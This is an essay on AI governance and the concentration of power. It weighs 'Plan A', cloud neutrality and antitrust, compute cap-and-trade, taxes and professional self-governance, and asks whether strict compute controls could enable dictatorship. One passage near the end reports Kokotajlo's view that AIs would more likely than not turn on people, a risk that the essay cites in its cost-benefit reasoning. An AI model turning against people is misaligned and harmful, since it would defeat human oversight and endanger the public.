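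People who can run a model on their own computer have some bargaining power with suppliers of hosted models, but less as the gap between the two models grows. Suppose a hosted service is worth $500 a month to a clinic, and the clinic's own model is worth $400 after running costs. The supplier can't charge more than $100, because above that price the clinic would be better off with its own model. If better hosted models raise the value of the service to $2,000, the supplier can charge up to $1,600. The clinic is never worse off than it would be with its own model, but the supplier can keep nearly all the benefit of the improvement.

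Having a computer at home that runs AI does little to replace the bargaining power that people get from their jobs. Employers and governments have to take workers seriously partly because they need their labour. If AI could do the work, a strike would be pointless, even if every striker had an AI system at home.

### Plan A's measures to spread power

Plan A deals more directly with the danger that Zuckerberg leaves open. It would require companies to publish their methods, and the agreed limit on capability would stop the leader from pulling away while others copied its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that these two measures would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. In the plan's scenario, AI becomes a commodity with many equivalent products, and regulation makes it as transparent as food with an ingredient label.

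The requirement to publish would also make research less profitable, since competitors could use a discovery at once. The plan's supporters count this as an advantage. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of them said they want progress to come mostly from additional chips, which governments can destroy if the agreement fails. Another participant objected that no government could take back a published method that turned out to be dangerous.

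Under Plan A, the United States and China would give other countries data centres and a share of AI's wealth in return for following the rules. The plan forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, including the leader, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This would be only a loose form of equality, since the leader could have four times as much compute as each of the others, or 31% of the total for all ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have met this standard at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind and Meta probably would have too, so Plan A would roughly double the number. It might do more good by keeping smaller companies from falling behind and ensuring that several of the ten were outside the United States.

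But all ten companies would depend on the US and Chinese governments. These two would set the limit on capability, and either could halt the chips. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A customer who disliked one company could go to nine others, but none could sell a more capable model than the two governments allowed.

The plan gives little detail on how the countries would decide. In its story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators are content, but American ones want to ban the method. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an international agreement should replace such contests with a procedure. One of the plan's authors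 replied that the team would welcome a better design, and that handling disputes case by case with full transparency would still be a significant improvement on the present. But the plan expects countries to ban whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe, so the countries with the most compute would have the most say.

The same essay casts doubt on the privacy that Alexander expects from Plan A. Worldwide, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents would run consumer services guaranteed to keep no records. Another 100 million could offer that protection with some probability, and up to 100 billion could run without it. The full guarantee would therefore cover about one chip in a million. Monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to most of what people asked AI to do. The plan's author answered that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private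 computing and without the ban on new open-weight models. This is an important concession to people with home computers, because the ban is the part of the plan that would harm them most, and supporters could drop it if the plan doesn't need it.

Plan A would also pay citizens a dividend that grows with the supply of compute, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The money would more than replace lost wages, but it wouldn't restore the power workers had when employers needed them. People would depend on the government to keep paying.

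Alexander fears that a government could ban open-weight models, which concentrates power, without making companies publish their algorithms, which disperses it. The critical essay similarly expected governments to drop the privacy guarantee. The plan's author replied that governments could corrupt any other plan too, and that Plan A at least creates more AI companies in more countries and lets the public see how they train their models. A commenter argued more generally that every plan that spreads power has a similar version that leaves power with the companies and governments carrying it out, and that they will always have reason to prefer that version.

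Legislators could make this harder by tying the ban on open weights to the publication rule in one law, so that the ban would lapse if the government stopped enforcing publication. A later legislature could change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

### Neutrality and antitrust

Goodman would start by regulating the companies that rent out compute. The proposal draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Technologies of Freedom*, a 1980s book about electronic publishing. Pool wanted governments to leave publishers alone but understood that publishers' freedom might require regulation of the networks that carried their work. Goodman would similarly make cloud companies serve customers without discrimination and connect with competing services where necessary. People could then build what they liked on those services, much as Zuckerberg wants.

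A neutrality rule wouldn't produce more chips, so during a shortage the regulator would have to decide whether customers should queue, bid or receive equal shares. The rule also wouldn't limit how many chips Google used for its own models, unless Google's cloud business had to treat Google DeepMind like any other customer.

Antitrust authorities could go further and force companies to separate their clouds from their AI laboratories, much as the American government separated AT&T's local telephone networks from its long-distance business in 1984. An independent Google cloud would have less reason to favour Google's models. But OpenAI and Anthropic lead the industry while owning very little compute, so separation might give them more cloud providers to choose from without reducing their power. Regulators would also need to examine contracts that reserve entire data centres for one customer,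 since these can shut out small firms even when the cloud provider is neutral.

American antitrust law would offer little protection to other countries. AI companies could cut weaker states off from compute or models during a dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, and proposes that middle-sized countries build frontier AI together, as European countries did with aircraft through Airbus. A joint project would give users another supplier and the partner countries more bargaining power. But the partners would have to compete with American companies that, according to the blueprint, were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

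### Tradable permits and taxes

Another proposal would make heavy users of compute pay lighter ones. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), Bornstein and Bedi suggest tradable allowances for the electricity that companies use for inference. They would exempt training because they think limits on development would harm research. A regulator would give out the allowances free each year to discourage companies from moving abroad. Each company's allowance would be *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is the amount of computation the company performs, *B* is the power that a fairly efficient company needs for each unit of computation, and *C* is an adjustment that the regulator can raise or lower.

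Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and *B* and *C* are both 1. Each company receives 100 allowances. If one needs only 80, it can sell the other 20 to a company that needs 120. Bornstein and Bedi expect start-ups to earn money this way and spend it on compute.

They also model how trading would affect the amount of computation a company uses. In the model, using *x* units of computation reduces the company's errors to 1/*x<sup>k</sup>*, each unit costs *a*, and an allowance for one unit sells for *b*. The company's best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup> without the scheme and (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup> with it, which is always lower. If *k* is 1 and an allowance costs three times as much as the computation, the company uses half as much computation as it would without the scheme. The number of free allowances doesn't affect this choice, because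 a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it.

The scheme would probably reduce waste, but it isn't a good way to spread power. It gives the most allowances to the companies that already do the most computation. Small companies may also be less efficient than Google, which Bornstein and Bedi credit with cutting emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. In that case, they would buy allowances from Google. The regulator could reduce *C* for a company that behaved like a monopolist, which might help start-ups more than trading would. But a leading company could still train ever larger models without needing any allowances.

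Plan A would use compute permits, tradable between countries, to stop any economy from more than doubling in a year. This could keep the United States and China from outgrowing each other, but each government would still have to decide which of its companies got the permits.

Schneier and Sanders would instead tax AI computation to give the public some of the profits, and would also support publicly controlled AI. They consider the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. A tax could easily exempt home computers and small firms. It would leave the hyperscalers in charge of their chips, but governments could use the money to help people who lost their jobs or to pay for public compute.

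### Decentralisation within limits

Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute, whom Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, doubts that spreading authority is enough to make people free. Chalmers wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern AI in the fields they understand. A medical association, for example, might set the rules for software that writes up consultations. Governments would remain responsible for problems these bodies can't handle, such as protecting the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities and couldn't gain control by winning over a single regulator.

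This suits the clinic well, because its doctors have some influence over a medical association and almost none over Google. But Chalmers accepts that a handful of laboratories would still make the most powerful models, however many such bodies there were. A medical association can tell doctors to stop buying a model, which worries a company that earns its money from customers. The association has little influence over a company that uses its most valuable AI inside the laboratory to build the next one.

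Two of the smaller measures that Plan A recommends would address this without a treaty. Governments could limit the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones they release. This could be dangerous if companies narrowed the gap by releasing models before they were safe, so a regulator would sometimes have to make them slow their internal work instead. Governments could also require companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute for customers and no more than 20% for research and development, which would turn Zuckerberg's promise of a "significant majority" into a legal obligation.

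### Whether controls could cause irreversible harm

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that strict controls are themselves dangerous, and that their supporters often leave this out when they describe a choice between a large risk of human extinction and a delay that will hardly matter in the long run. Whoever controlled the world's compute would have great power and might use it to rule permanently, especially while democracies are already weakening. Such a future might be worse than extinction if it contained enough suffering.

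Supporters of central control sometimes reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. thedavidsj, who had a leading role in advising the American government on export controls for AI chips, thinks the comparison fails. Large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can prevent bomb-making without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and identifying the dangerous ones may require monitoring what people do with the chips. thedavidsj spent months searching for a technical way to do this without invading users' privacy and concluded that there probably isn't one. Petrie and Aarne's sealed processor is a proposal for a limited version of such a method.

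Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that technology companies have already gained an outsized share of power. He doesn't think anyone can dismiss that danger as speculative, and he asks those who reject the plan how they would prevent it. This is a good reply to people who would do nothing, but it is less effective against thedavidsj, who accepts some export controls and customer checks and objects only to the drastic measures.

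Barak bases a related objection on American history. He thinks Americans gave up too much freedom in response to two real threats, Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance. He favours safeguards that researchers can test, and warns that centralised methods may never lead to a decentralised future.

How much danger a person should accept from the controls depends on how much danger they expect from AI. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad and isn't already included in the 15%, the controls would have to raise the risk of one by more than about 35 percentage points before they did more harm than good. Someone who put the danger from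 AI at 2% should reject any controls that raised the risk of dictatorship by 3 points.

Nobody can measure either risk well, which is a reason to start with controls that a later government could easily remove, such as a register of the largest data centres, rather than build a shut-off switch into every chip. Alexander also recommends low-risk, reversible steps for now.
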